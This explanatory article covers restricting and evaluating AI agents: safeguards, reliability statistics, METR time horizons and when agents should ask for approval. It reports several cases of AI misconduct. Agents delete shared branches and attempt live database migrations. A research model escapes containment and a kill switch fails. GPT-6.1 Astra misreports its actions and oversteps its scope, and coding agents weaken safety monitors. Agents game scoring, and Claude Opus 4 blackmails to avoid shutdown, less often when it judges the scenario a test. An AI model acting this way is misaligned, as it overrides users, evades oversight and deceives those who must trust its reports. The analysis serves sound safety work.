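**Read-only access** prevents wrong changes from any of the four causes, but it removes most of the agent's usefulness. The refund agent could look up an order and recommend a refund, but an employee would have to pay it. Read-only access also doesn't stop leaks if the agent can send messages.

**Narrow credentials** give an agent only the access its task needs. A credential is whatever lets the agent into a system, such as a password or key. For example, Meta's agent, Muse, can pay through Link, a service from the payments company Stripe. When a business does not accept Link, Link gives Muse a single-use virtual card that covers only the approved purchase. If someone planted instructions to buy something else, the card would not work for that purchase. Narrow credentials are also a strong defence against an agent that goes beyond its task. However,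 they limit the information the agent can use. A shop's agent that sees only one customer's orders cannot notice that the same person has claimed refunds through three accounts.

**An isolated test environment** works best when an agent might misjudge the effects of its actions, because people can see what an action does before it affects anything real. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring and anything that requires network access breaks the isolation. The agent also has to issue real refunds eventually. Yoon describes how PostHog moved to live use gradually. When an engineer there had an agent rewrite a component that handles every query in the product, the company first ran the new version in "shadow mode" on the live system, then switched over in stages. A test environment offers less protection against an agent with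 its own goal, because the agent might behave well during the test and differently afterwards.

A list of **forbidden actions** is useful when the agent needs a powerful tool but not everything the tool can do. Claude Code's automatic mode comes with more than twenty rules that block actions such as mass-deleting cloud storage, disabling logs, running code from untrusted sources and changing shared resources that the agent did not create. Some harmless actions match a forbidden description, so Anthropic also has to maintain a list of exceptions, such as installing software that the project has already declared. If the agent can do its job without a tool, removing the tool is simpler than writing rules for it.

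**Spending caps** limit the total an agent can pay out, though they don't make a wrong refund less likely. If a fault made the refund agent pay out $1,000 a hundred times in one day, the shop would lose $100,000. With the daily cap, it would lose at most $5,000. On busy days, the cap can also delay refunds that customers are owed. If a hundred customers are owed $60 each on a day after Christmas, the agent can pay 83 of them before it reaches the limit, and the other 17 have to wait.

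**Time limits** keep permission from lasting longer than it is needed. In xAI's system, a request for approval expires after about ten minutes if it comes from work that started without the user, such as a scheduled routine. This prevents someone from approving an action hours later, when the facts have changed, but the agent may get nothing done while its user is away.

**Delayed execution** gives people time to catch a mistake before it takes effect. The refund agent's payments leave the next morning, so an employee who sees forty identical refunds in the queue can cancel them. This only helps if someone checks the queue. The delay does little harm here because customers are used to waiting for refunds, but it would make an agent that buys concert tickets useless.

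**Backups** make it possible to undo some actions that would otherwise be permanent. They can restore a deleted account, but they can't reverse a payment or unsend an email, and the shop loses any changes made since the last backup. The agent should have no access to the backups, or one mistake could destroy both the data and its backup. This matters even more if the agent is following an attacker's instructions or its own goal, since it might delete the backups deliberately.

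**A stop command** barely reduces an agent's usefulness and works whatever the cause of the problem, but it only takes effect once someone uses it. An agent that issues a $50 refund every second would pay out $3,000 in the minute it takes a manager to find the button. The command also has to cancel pending payments, and it has to run outside the agent so that it works even if the agent doesn't cooperate.

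Despite these drawbacks, Safin and Balta argue that restricting what an agent can affect may allow it to work with less human involvement. For example, with a $5,000 daily cap and an overnight delay, the shop can let the refund agent handle a $40 refund alone, which would be reckless if the agent had unrestricted access to the company's bank account.

### Deleted branches and a live database

Anthropic has published several entries from its internal log of its agents' misbehaviour. In one, a user asked a programming agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are separate lines of work within a software project, stored either locally on the user's own machine or remotely on a server that colleagues usually share. The agent listed the remote branches and deleted those that matched a pattern. Anthropic attributes the deletion to a misinterpreted instruction.

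This deletion would have received a dangerous rating. Anthropic considers it irreversible, it could affect everyone with work on the server, and the user may have meant only the local branches. The agent was trying to help but did more than the user asked.

The agent's credential let it delete shared branches, though it didn't need that access to tidy the user's own machine. If the credential had only allowed it to read the shared server and add work to it, the attempt to delete the branches would have failed with an error message. A user who wanted to delete the remote branches would have had to do it personally, which is a minor inconvenience. Anthropic instead presents the case as something its automated reviewer would now block. Relying on the reviewer keeps the agent more useful, but the reviewer has to judge every such request correctly, whereas a credential without delete permission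 blocks every deletion.

The same log records an agent that attempted migrations on a production database. A migration changes how a database is organised, and a production database is the live one that customers depend on, so a bad migration can damage every record at once. Anthropic describes this as another case of an agent taking initiative the user had not intended. A developer can protect the live database by giving the agent a copy to work on and keeping the live one's password out of its reach. The developer then has to maintain the copy and run the final migration separately.

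### What Muse and Dots must confirm

Consumers now face the same decisions as the shop, usually with less time to think about them. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes a personal agent with its own virtual computer and browser in the cloud. It can send email, book travel, fill in forms and negotiate on the user's behalf, and it keeps working after the user closes the app.

Muse users choose which apps to connect and how much access to give. For example, they can let Muse only read their email, or send email too. Muse checks with the user before "sensitive actions like sending an email or making a purchase". It can use stored passwords and payment methods without seeing them. It also shows the user a record of what it has done and what it plans to do. Users can change its access or disconnect a service at any time.

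Meta uses a separate agent called Sentinel to enforce these limits rather than relying on Muse to observe them. Sentinel runs on the same virtual computer as Muse, and nothing Muse does reaches the internet without Sentinel's approval. Sentinel allows an action, blocks it or sends it to the user, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Permissions can cover as little as a single task or transaction.

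Meta's announcement gives emails and purchases as examples of sensitive actions, but it does not specify whether accepting a price in a negotiation or submitting a form that commits the user to something also counts. A user who cares about such cases would do better to withhold the relevant access than to rely on a confirmation prompt.

OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can make purchases through ChatGPT Wallet, which the company launched in November 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) states that agents can pay without access to the user's card details and that every purchase requires a security check. Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026) reports that the user reviews the items, sees the total, picks a card and approves the payment with a face or fingerprint scan.

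OpenAI told customers that it expects them eventually to delegate purchases entirely, within spending limits, product categories or time periods that they approve in advance. This would replace a confirmation for each purchase with caps, forbidden actions and time limits much like the shop's. It could be an improvement for someone who buys the same groceries every week, but a weekly budget is a poor substitute for looking at the item before a rare and expensive purchase.

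Other companies can also restrict these agents, whatever the user has allowed. Steele reports that Amazon moved almost immediately to block Muse from shopping on its site, and that United Airlines has announced limits on agents' access to its platforms.

### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

AI developers also need such limits before they release a model, because models in training run code and use tools and may not yet have been through safety training.

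In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. The pause followed a security incident involving Hugging Face and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have critical cyberattack abilities. OpenAI began to require stronger sandboxes for any work that runs model-written code. It also separated riskier work from the internet so that one compromised component should not be enough to open a connection, and it cut back standing privileges, meaning access that remains available when nobody needs it. The company reported "great cost and delays" to its research. Monitoring alone added roughly 20 per cent to the computing power used by the monitored models.

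On 20 September, while these measures were still being introduced, a research model gained limited access to the internet. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported that an agent in a training run had got past OpenAI's restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. The company paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reported that a kill switch failed, which shows that stop commands need testing as much as any other safeguard.

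On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier training run of this kind continues. The company hopes these documents will develop into full "safety cases", the evidence-based arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power, but admits that making them as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries will be hard.

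The largest change is that OpenAI's frontier models no longer have internet access during training, according to *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 23 October 2026). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company resumed frontier training with stronger defences, including offline environments behind several layers of isolation. OpenAI had its strongest models attack those barriers, and the models found weaknesses. This supports using several layers, since any one of them may have a flaw that its designers missed. The drawback is that a model cannot practise on the live web, even if it will later be used there.

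OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out rules for keeping models in sandboxes during research, including two ways to stop a model. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that a training job now stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. For other problems, a central system can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

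Those 35 seconds start only when someone gives the order. The targets OpenAI set in August allowed up to 30 minutes for an alert after monitoring detected a concern, then another 30 minutes for staff to rule out a false alarm before they were expected to pause the work. A model could therefore keep running for an hour before anyone gave the order. The automatic stop removes that wait when a model reaches the internet, if the monitoring detects it.

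## Measuring whether the agent is reliable enough

Limits and stop commands reduce the damage from a mistake, but someone still has to estimate how often the agent will make one. The usual estimate is the average success rate, the share of test tasks the agent completes correctly. However, an agent with a higher success rate can lose more money. Suppose the shop tries two refund agents on 10,000 requests each. Agent A gets 98 per cent right, and each of its 200 errors is a $10 underpayment that an employee corrects when the customer complains. Agent B gets 99.8 per cent right, but each of its 20 errors is a $900 refund to someone the shop owed nothing. A's errors cost $2,000 and B's cost $18,000, even though all of B's payments are under the $1,000 cap.

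The shop would do better to count each kind of failure separately and multiply its rate by its cost. It also needs to know how the agent got its results. If a programming agent fixes a bug by switching off a colleague's security check, a test that covers only the bug would count this as a success.

### The arithmetic of long tasks

Small error rates add up over a long task. Suppose a task has n steps, the agent gets each one right with probability p, and the errors are independent, meaning that one error makes another neither more nor less likely. Then:

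P(no errors) = pⁿ

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | Almost never |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that is 99 per cent reliable at each step will complete 100 steps without an error about 37 per cent of the time. If the task becomes ten times longer, the error rate per step has to fall to about a tenth of its previous level to keep the same chance of success.

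Real agents don't follow this formula exactly, partly because they see the result of each action before choosing the next and can fix some mistakes. If an agent errs on 1 per cent of steps but fixes nine errors out of ten, only 0.1 per cent of steps leave a lasting error, and its chance of completing 100 steps successfully rises from 37 to 90 per cent. Mistakes are easiest to fix when they are obvious and reversible, as when a new program crashes on a test machine. A refund to the wrong person produces no error message, and the agent can't get the money back. Fixing errors may therefore raise an agent's average success rate a lot while barely reducing its most serious failures.

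Errors can also share a cause. Suppose an agent misunderstands one task in 100, gets every step of it wrong, and otherwise makes no mistakes. It still errs on 1 per cent of steps, but it completes 99 per cent of its 100-step tasks instead of 37 per cent. But its failures come in clusters. If the refund agent counts the 30-day return period from the order date instead of the delivery date, it will wrongly refuse customers whose parcels were late, and a postal strike could produce hundreds of these refusals in a week.

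OpenAI had a small cluster of this kind in its mathematical research. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three AI-generated manuscripts on 7 October after a sign error undermined one argument and the work that depended on it.

Testers can't calculate an agent's reliability on a long task from its reliability on single steps, because the agent may repair its earlier mistakes and several mistakes may share a cause. They have to run the whole task many times.

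### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent completes n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate, known as the "rule of three". An agent with a failure rate above that bound would have less than a one in 20 chance of completing all n trials without a failure.

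For the refund agent, 300 clean trials show only that the failure rate is probably below 1 per cent. Lowering that bound to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials. One failure in the first 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6 per cent. By the same rule, a perfect record in the 250-case stage of Utah's prescription pilot would put the bound at about 1.2 per cent.

Whether 1 per cent is good enough depends on the cost of a failure. Suppose the shop gets 18,000 refund requests a year, and an employee paid $25 an hour needs two minutes to check each one. Checking them all takes 600 hours and costs $15,000. If the agent wrongly pays 1 per cent of the requests and a typical refund is $60, the shop loses $10,800 a year without checks, which is less than the checks cost. For small refunds, 300 clean trials may therefore be enough evidence to let the agent pay alone. If the wrong payments were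 all close to the $1,000 cap, the loss would be nearly $180,000. The shop would want much stronger evidence before dropping the check on large refunds, and 30,000 trials would take 20 months at its present volume.

All of this assumes that the trials resemble later use. Trials run in June, for example, don't cover the Christmas rush. If only ten of the 300 trials involved a disputed delivery, those ten are very weak evidence of how reliably the agent handles such disputes, since an agent that gets a quarter of them wrong would still have about a 6 per cent chance of handling all ten correctly. Fraudsters are a harder problem because they don't send a random sample of messages. Once one of them finds wording that works, others will copy it, and the failure rate can jump suddenly. A new model or a new tool also changes the agent, so trials of the old version are weaker evidence about the new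 one.

The count depends on noticing failures, too. A wrong refund that nobody spots goes into the record as a success.

### METR's time horizon

Few organisations can run thousands of their own trials, so many people use published measurements. The best known comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task that METR predicts the model will complete with a given reliability. Task length is measured by how long a human expert needs. A model with a 50 per cent horizon of two hours should therefore succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours.

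METR pays skilled professionals to attempt its tasks, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. The curve can be written as:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the 50 per cent horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

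Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports figures that METR published in May 2026 for the best public models of February and March. The 50 per cent horizon was about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 61 hours, and the 80 per cent horizon was about an hour and a half. Those two horizons give a b of about two-thirds in the formula, and extending the same curve to 99 per cent reliability gives a horizon of about 45 seconds.

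The 45-second figure is a rough estimate rather than a measurement. METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The curve is also unreliable for short tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as the time humans need rises from 2 to 30 minutes, but get steadily harder beyond that. Still, the estimate gives an idea of how much shorter than the 50 per cent horizon tasks may have to be for an agent to reach the reliability that anyone would want for unsupervised payments.

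The horizon has grown since then, and METR has struggled to measure it. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that relatively few of its tasks were beyond the newest models, and in May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

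METR's headline figure is normally the 50 per cent horizon. Metavert calculates that the 80 per cent horizon of earlier models was four to ten times shorter. If the new figure is also a 50 per cent horizon and the same ratio applies, these models would still fail one time in five on tasks that take a person between half a day and about a day.

METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more certain than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, added the uncertainty in the human times to METR's analysis. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. Although such an error matters little to someone forecasting AI progress, it matters a great deal to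 someone deciding whether an agent can be trusted with a four-hour job today.

### Why a 50 per cent horizon is no licence

A time horizon measures a task's difficulty. METR explicitly rejects the common reading that it is how long an agent can safely run by itself. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would.

A 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which the agent fails as often as it succeeds. That may be acceptable for writing a program that someone will test before using, because a failed attempt wastes only some computing time. Failure is similarly harmless in most of METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have clear instructions and automatic scoring. A failed attempt gets the same score whether the agent gave up or took actions that would have wiped a customer's database in real use.

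The average also hides differences between tasks of similar length. METR looked at how GPT-5, a 2025 model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The model succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If an organisation can identify which of its own tasks an agent always completes, it can give the agent more freedom on those. Retrying won't help with tasks the agent always fails.

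Some recorded successes aren't real. According to Metavert, METR's May report found that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16 per cent of the runs scored as successes to be illegitimate, for instance because the agent had exploited a flaw in the scoring. An organisation that scores its own trials automatically could also count illegitimate runs as successes without knowing it.

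### Uneven results across kinds of work

For its November update, METR also tested models on work that needs judgment. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff rated none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is probably partly because developers can more easily train models on work that a computer can check, such as code and mathematics.

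OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, shows similar unevenness inside a single company. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures, which are OpenAI's estimates of how often its agents completed research tasks without human help:

| Research task | Earlier | Latest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
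| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | – | 79% (August to mid-October) |
| Writing code that runs finished models | – | 25% (August to mid-October) |

A manager who knew only the 46 per cent would probably supervise the monitoring too closely and the coding too loosely, because the agent is far more reliable at monitoring. But the supervision each task needs also depends on how much a failure could cost, and failures in monitoring could cost more. An engineer may find out about bad code from a failed test within minutes, while a fault the agent overlooks in a training run could waste days of expensive computing before anyone notices.

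OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so some of the improvement since March could come from better delegation. The results also depend on how the company counts success. The Rundown AI noted in an account of OpenAI's September figures that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed human intervention, and that the charts left out uncertain outcomes. If 40 tasks out of 100 succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear, for example, leaving out the unclear ones gives a success rate of 50 per cent, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40 to 60 per cent.

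The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) covers a wider range of work. It tests agents on real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as architecture, video animation and product design. An agent succeeds if its result is judged at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects.

GPT-5 was available by then, with a horizon of more than two hours on METR's tasks, yet even the best agent failed on almost all of these freelance projects. Both results are more than a year old, and today's agents probably do much better. The two tests also differ in too many ways for a strict comparison. But they give an organisation good reason not to assume that an agent that excels at programming will be equally reliable at designing a brochure, or at handling refunds, which neither test covers.

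### Conduct and the GPT-6.1 Astra decision

A more competent agent does not necessarily behave better. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October 2026, was better than the company's earlier models at completing difficult tasks from start to finish without human help. A test of competence alone would have justified giving it more autonomy.

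OpenAI cancelled the model's release in late September. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told Zeff that the model was worse than its predecessor in two respects: it was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that it did worse on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and one of how it reported its actions. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company confirmed the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

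Dishonest reporting is especially damaging because so much other evidence depends on the agent's reports. If the refund agent claims to have checked the delivery date when it hasn't, an employee reading its log will count the case as clean, and dozens of the shop's 300 supposedly clean trials may not have been clean. The shop can guard against this by comparing the agent's account with records the agent can't edit, such as the payment system's log.

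Those records also need protection from the agent. EconoTimes reports that two of OpenAI's internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to an OpenAI incident report of 20 October.

Conduct is also harder to measure than competence because most tasks give an agent no reason to overstep. Suppose only one refund request in 100 gives the agent a reason to exceed its authority. The shop's 300 clean trials then include only about three that test whether it will. The rule of three is too rough for so few trials, but an exact calculation shows that an agent that overstepped in 60 per cent of such cases would still have about a 6 per cent chance of passing all three.

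Testers therefore have to create the temptations themselves. For the refund agent, they could write a few hundred messages in which the customer complains but doesn't ask for money, or in which a stranger's instructions are hidden below the signature. The right response is often to do nothing, and the scoring has to reward that, as some tests already do. For example, Lassiter and Bent describe MultiCAT-Bench, a test of tool use that marks an agent correct if it makes no tool call when none was needed.

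### Models that recognise a test

A model may also realise that invented messages are invented. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) asked models to tell test transcripts from real ones. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have rated the test as more test-like about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. Both models and people found tests easier to spot in transcripts of agents at work than in chats. These models are now old, and newer ones may well be better at spotting tests.

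There is evidence that recognising a test can change how a model behaves. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic gave models control of a fictional company's email. Each model learned that an executive was about to shut it down and was also having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one version, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether the situation was a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it stated that it was a test.

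That gap doesn't prove that the belief caused the behaviour. The researchers did not control what the model concluded, and a model already inclined towards blackmail might have been more likely to treat the scenario as real. What a model writes about its beliefs may also be a poor guide to what causes its actions. But the gap is large enough that a tester should take seriously the possibility that the belief affected the behaviour.

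If a model behaves better in tests than in real use, running more tests won't show how reliable it is in real use. Each additional test without a failure would lower the rule of three's upper bound on the failure rate in tests, but the rate in real use could still be much higher. Bad results remain informative, because such a model will probably do at least as badly in real use. OpenAI therefore had good reason to act on the dishonesty and overstepping it found when testing GPT-6.1 Astra. A perfect score deserves less confidence than a bad result if the model can recognise tests.

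The shop can reduce the problem by using real requests. For a few weeks, the agent could read emails as they arrive and decide on each refund, while an employee makes the real decision. The payment system would send the agent the same confirmation whatever the employee decides, so the agent would have few clues that its decisions had no effect. This trial would show how the agent handles ordinary requests, but it would include few of the rare temptations, so the shop would still need the invented messages. The shop should also keep checking a random sample of refunds after launch, because only then can it see whether the agent behaves differently when the money is real.

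## Deciding when the agent should act and when it should ask

The shop can't decide from an error rate alone which refunds an employee should approve in advance. In an approval prompt, the agent asks a person to allow one action before taking it. Every prompt takes time, but it helps only when the action is wrong and the person notices. Let q be the chance that the proposed action is wrong, L the loss if a wrong action goes ahead, c the cost of asking, and r the reviewer's catch rate (the share of wrong actions that the reviewer stops).

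If the agent acts alone, the shop loses q × L on average. If the agent asks, the shop pays c and still loses (1 − r) × q × L from the errors that the reviewer misses. Assuming that the reviewer approves every correct action, asking is better when:

r × q × L > c

Suppose 1 per cent of the refund agent's proposed payments are wrong, a wrong payment loses the full amount, and each prompt costs $2. About 83 cents of that is for two minutes of an employee's time, and the rest is for the interruption and the customer's wait. For a $1,000 refund, a reviewer who catches every error saves an average of $10 per prompt, so the agent should ask. A reviewer who catches only 13.6 per cent of errors, as paid testers did with dangerous commands in an experiment by Anthropic, saves an average of $1.36, so the prompt costs more than it saves.

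| Action (q = 1%) | Loss if wrong | Saving per prompt, perfect reviewer | Saving per prompt, 13.6% reviewer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refund $20 | $20 | $0.20 | $0.03 |
| Refund $1,000 | $1,000 | $10 | $1.36 |
| Close a business account | $20,000 | $200 | $27.20 |

A $20 refund isn't worth reviewing in advance, because even with a perfect reviewer, prompts only pay for themselves on refunds of $200 or more. If the reviewer catches only 13.6 per cent of mistakes, that threshold rises to about $1,470. The agent's refunds are capped at $1,000, so none of them would justify a prompt to that reviewer.

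The figure for the business account is based on a wrong closure that stops a customer from ordering stock in its busiest week and drives it to a competitor. The shop can restore the data for 30 days, but that may not bring the customer back. Here even the weak reviewer is worth far more than $2. For its programming agent, Anthropic similarly recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, even though its automated reviewer did much better than the testers.

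### Refusing and doing nothing

Reviewers also reject some actions that were correct. If f is the share of correct actions they reject and V is what a correct action is worth, the condition for asking becomes:

r × q × L > c + f × (1 − q) × V

Suppose a correct $1,000 refund is worth $30 to the shop in repeat business, and the employee wrongly rejects 3 per cent of correct refunds. Each prompt then costs another 89 cents on average. The employee would have to catch about 29 per cent of the errors to make the prompt worthwhile, compared with 20 per cent if they never rejected a correct refund.

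Both versions of the rule compare asking with acting, but sometimes the agent should do neither. The next table shows the average result for a $1,000 refund when the chance of an error is 1 per cent and 5 per cent. It ignores false blocks.

| Choice | q = 1% | q = 5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pay without asking | +$19.70 | −$21.50 |
| Ask a reviewer who catches 13.6% | +$19.06 | −$16.70 |
| Ask a perfect reviewer | +$27.70 | +$26.50 |
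| Do nothing | $0 | $0 |

At 5 per cent, the shop does better by asking the weak reviewer than by letting the agent act alone, but it loses money either way and should leave the refund unpaid until someone can investigate properly. The same is true of the business account. Even after the weak reviewer has checked, each closure carries an average loss of nearly $173, far more than closing an account promptly is worth. The shop should leave closures to the confirmation link it sends to the account's owner.

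### What one more prompt costs

The rule treats r as fixed, but the testers in Anthropic's experiment stopped about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Some of that drop may have occurred because hasty testers got through more prompts, but if fatigue caused any of it, each prompt makes later ones less useful.

If the decline were steady, each prompt would lower the catch rate by about 0.24 percentage points. Suppose the same employee will also review ten $1,000 refunds and one business account closure later that day. Without review, those eleven actions together would lose the shop $300 on average. One extra prompt beforehand would add about 72 cents to the shop's losses, from errors the employee would otherwise have caught. Asking about a $20 refund would then cost $2.72 instead of $2, though the question is worth at most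 20 cents.

Asking fewer, larger questions may help. Users of Claude Code reject 39 per cent of the plans that it presents for approval, but only 3 per cent of its permission prompts. This suggests that people read plans more carefully, although they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because they found a mistake. The refund agent could similarly collect the day's large refunds into one list for an employee to review in the afternoon. The employee may also notice patterns across the requests, such as six customers using the same unusual phrase.

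### Horvitz's scheduling assistant

Software chose between acting and asking in this way long before language models. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Eric Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that worked with Outlook's email and calendar. "Mixed-initiative" means that either the user or the software can take the next step. When the user opened an email, LookOut, which had learned from about 1,000 earlier messages, estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. It then drafted an appointment, asked the user whether they wanted one, or did nothing.

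LookOut chose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If p is the probability that the user wants an appointment, then:

value of acting = p × (value if wanted) + (1 − p) × (value if unwanted)

The formulas for asking and doing nothing have the same form. Suppose acting scores 1 if the user wants an appointment and 0 if not, doing nothing scores the reverse, and asking scores 0.8 in both cases. If p is the probability that the user wants an appointment, LookOut should do nothing when p is below 0.2, act when it is above 0.8, and ask in between. If the user finds questions more annoying, so that asking scores only 0.6, LookOut should ask only when p is between 0.4 and 0.6.

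These thresholds depend on the circumstances. Horvitz points out that an unwanted window does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the software should require a higher probability that the user wants the window before opening it. LookOut also waited longer to offer help with long messages, because users took longer to be ready for it.

LookOut's users could also set the two thresholds themselves. Horvitz observes that anyone who does this implicitly puts values on the outcomes. A shop does the same when it tells its agent to ask about any refund above $500. If q is 1 per cent and c is $2, that instruction makes sense only if the reviewer catches about 40 per cent of errors, so a manager who doubts that figure should move the threshold.

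LookOut could also do only part of a task. When it could not work out the time of a meeting, it displayed the relevant week and left the rest to the user. Similarly, if a refund agent has established that a customer is owed at least $300 but can't determine whether the right amount is $900, it could pay the $300 immediately and ask about the remainder.

However, LookOut's questions were easier to answer than most approval prompts. It asked people what they wanted, which they usually know. Someone approving a command may instead have to predict its effect on a system they can't see, and there is no reason to expect them to be nearly as reliable at that.

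### Why an uncertain agent gains by deferring

LookOut asked because its designers had programmed it to weigh the value of asking. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examined whether an agent could have a reason of its own to let a person stop it. An agent with a fixed goal has a reason to resist being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off.

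"The Off-Switch Game" models an agent that can act immediately, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the agent off. The agent tries to do what is best for the person, but only the person knows how much the action is worth to them.

Suppose an AI travel agent could move its user to an earlier flight. It estimates a 60 per cent chance that the change is worth $100 to her and a 40 per cent chance that it costs her $100.

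- If it rebooks without asking, the average result is 0.6 × $100 − 0.4 × $100 = $20.
- If it switches itself off, the result is $0.
- If it asks, and she always answers correctly, she accepts the good changes and refuses the bad ones, so the average result is 0.6 × $100 = $60.

The agent gains $40 for her by asking. More generally, the gain is the smaller of two amounts:

gain from asking = min(chance of benefit × average benefit, chance of harm × average harm)

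When the agent's best guess is to act, as it is here, the gain is q × L, the chance of harm times the average harm. A perfect reviewer saves the same amount under the shop's rule. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the gain is never negative if the person is rational, and is positive whenever the agent thinks the action could turn out well or badly. An agent like this has no reason to disable its off switch, because the person's decision to use the switch is useful information about what she wants.

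The gain from asking shrinks as the agent becomes more certain. If it is 99 per cent sure that the user wants the earlier flight, asking is worth only $1 to her, and even a small cost of asking would cancel that.

In the original game, the agent loses nothing by asking. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, an essay on the theory behind the game, drops this assumption and finds that the best agent will sometimes act without asking. (In CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an agent learns what a person wants by working with them. A corrigible agent is one that lets people correct it.) The essay's example is a household robot that asks whether to shut down before it picks up each mug, which would be safe but practically useless. The essay also points out that people judge long plans less reliably than small steps, but that approving every step takes much more of their time. So the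 shop's afternoon list should be short enough for an employee to check each refund on it.

### When the person makes mistakes

Suppose the traveller answers wrongly 10 per cent of the time, perhaps because she misreads the date. Asking is then worth $50 on average instead of $60, which is still better than the $20 from acting alone. Asking remains better as long as she is wrong less than 40 per cent of the time. But if the agent is 99 per cent sure, it should ask only if she is wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later worked out what the agent should do for any pattern of human error.

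*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies an agent that receives a series of orders. The agent can obey each order literally, or use all of them to infer what the person wants and act on that. If the person sometimes gives bad orders and the agent's model of their preferences is sound, the agent that infers does better on average. To do better, it must sometimes disobey, because an agent that always obeys carries out every mistaken order.

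The advantage can disappear when the model leaves out something the person cares about. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, an agent whose model lacked relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that simply obeyed. Suppose the refund agent's model covers prices and delivery dates but not the shop's relationships with its suppliers. If a manager orders a refund to a supplier's director outside the normal period, the agent will mistake the deliberate decision for an error. Adding irrelevant features did much less harm in the simulations, because it made the agent more obedient, and the agent still did better than one that simply obeyed.

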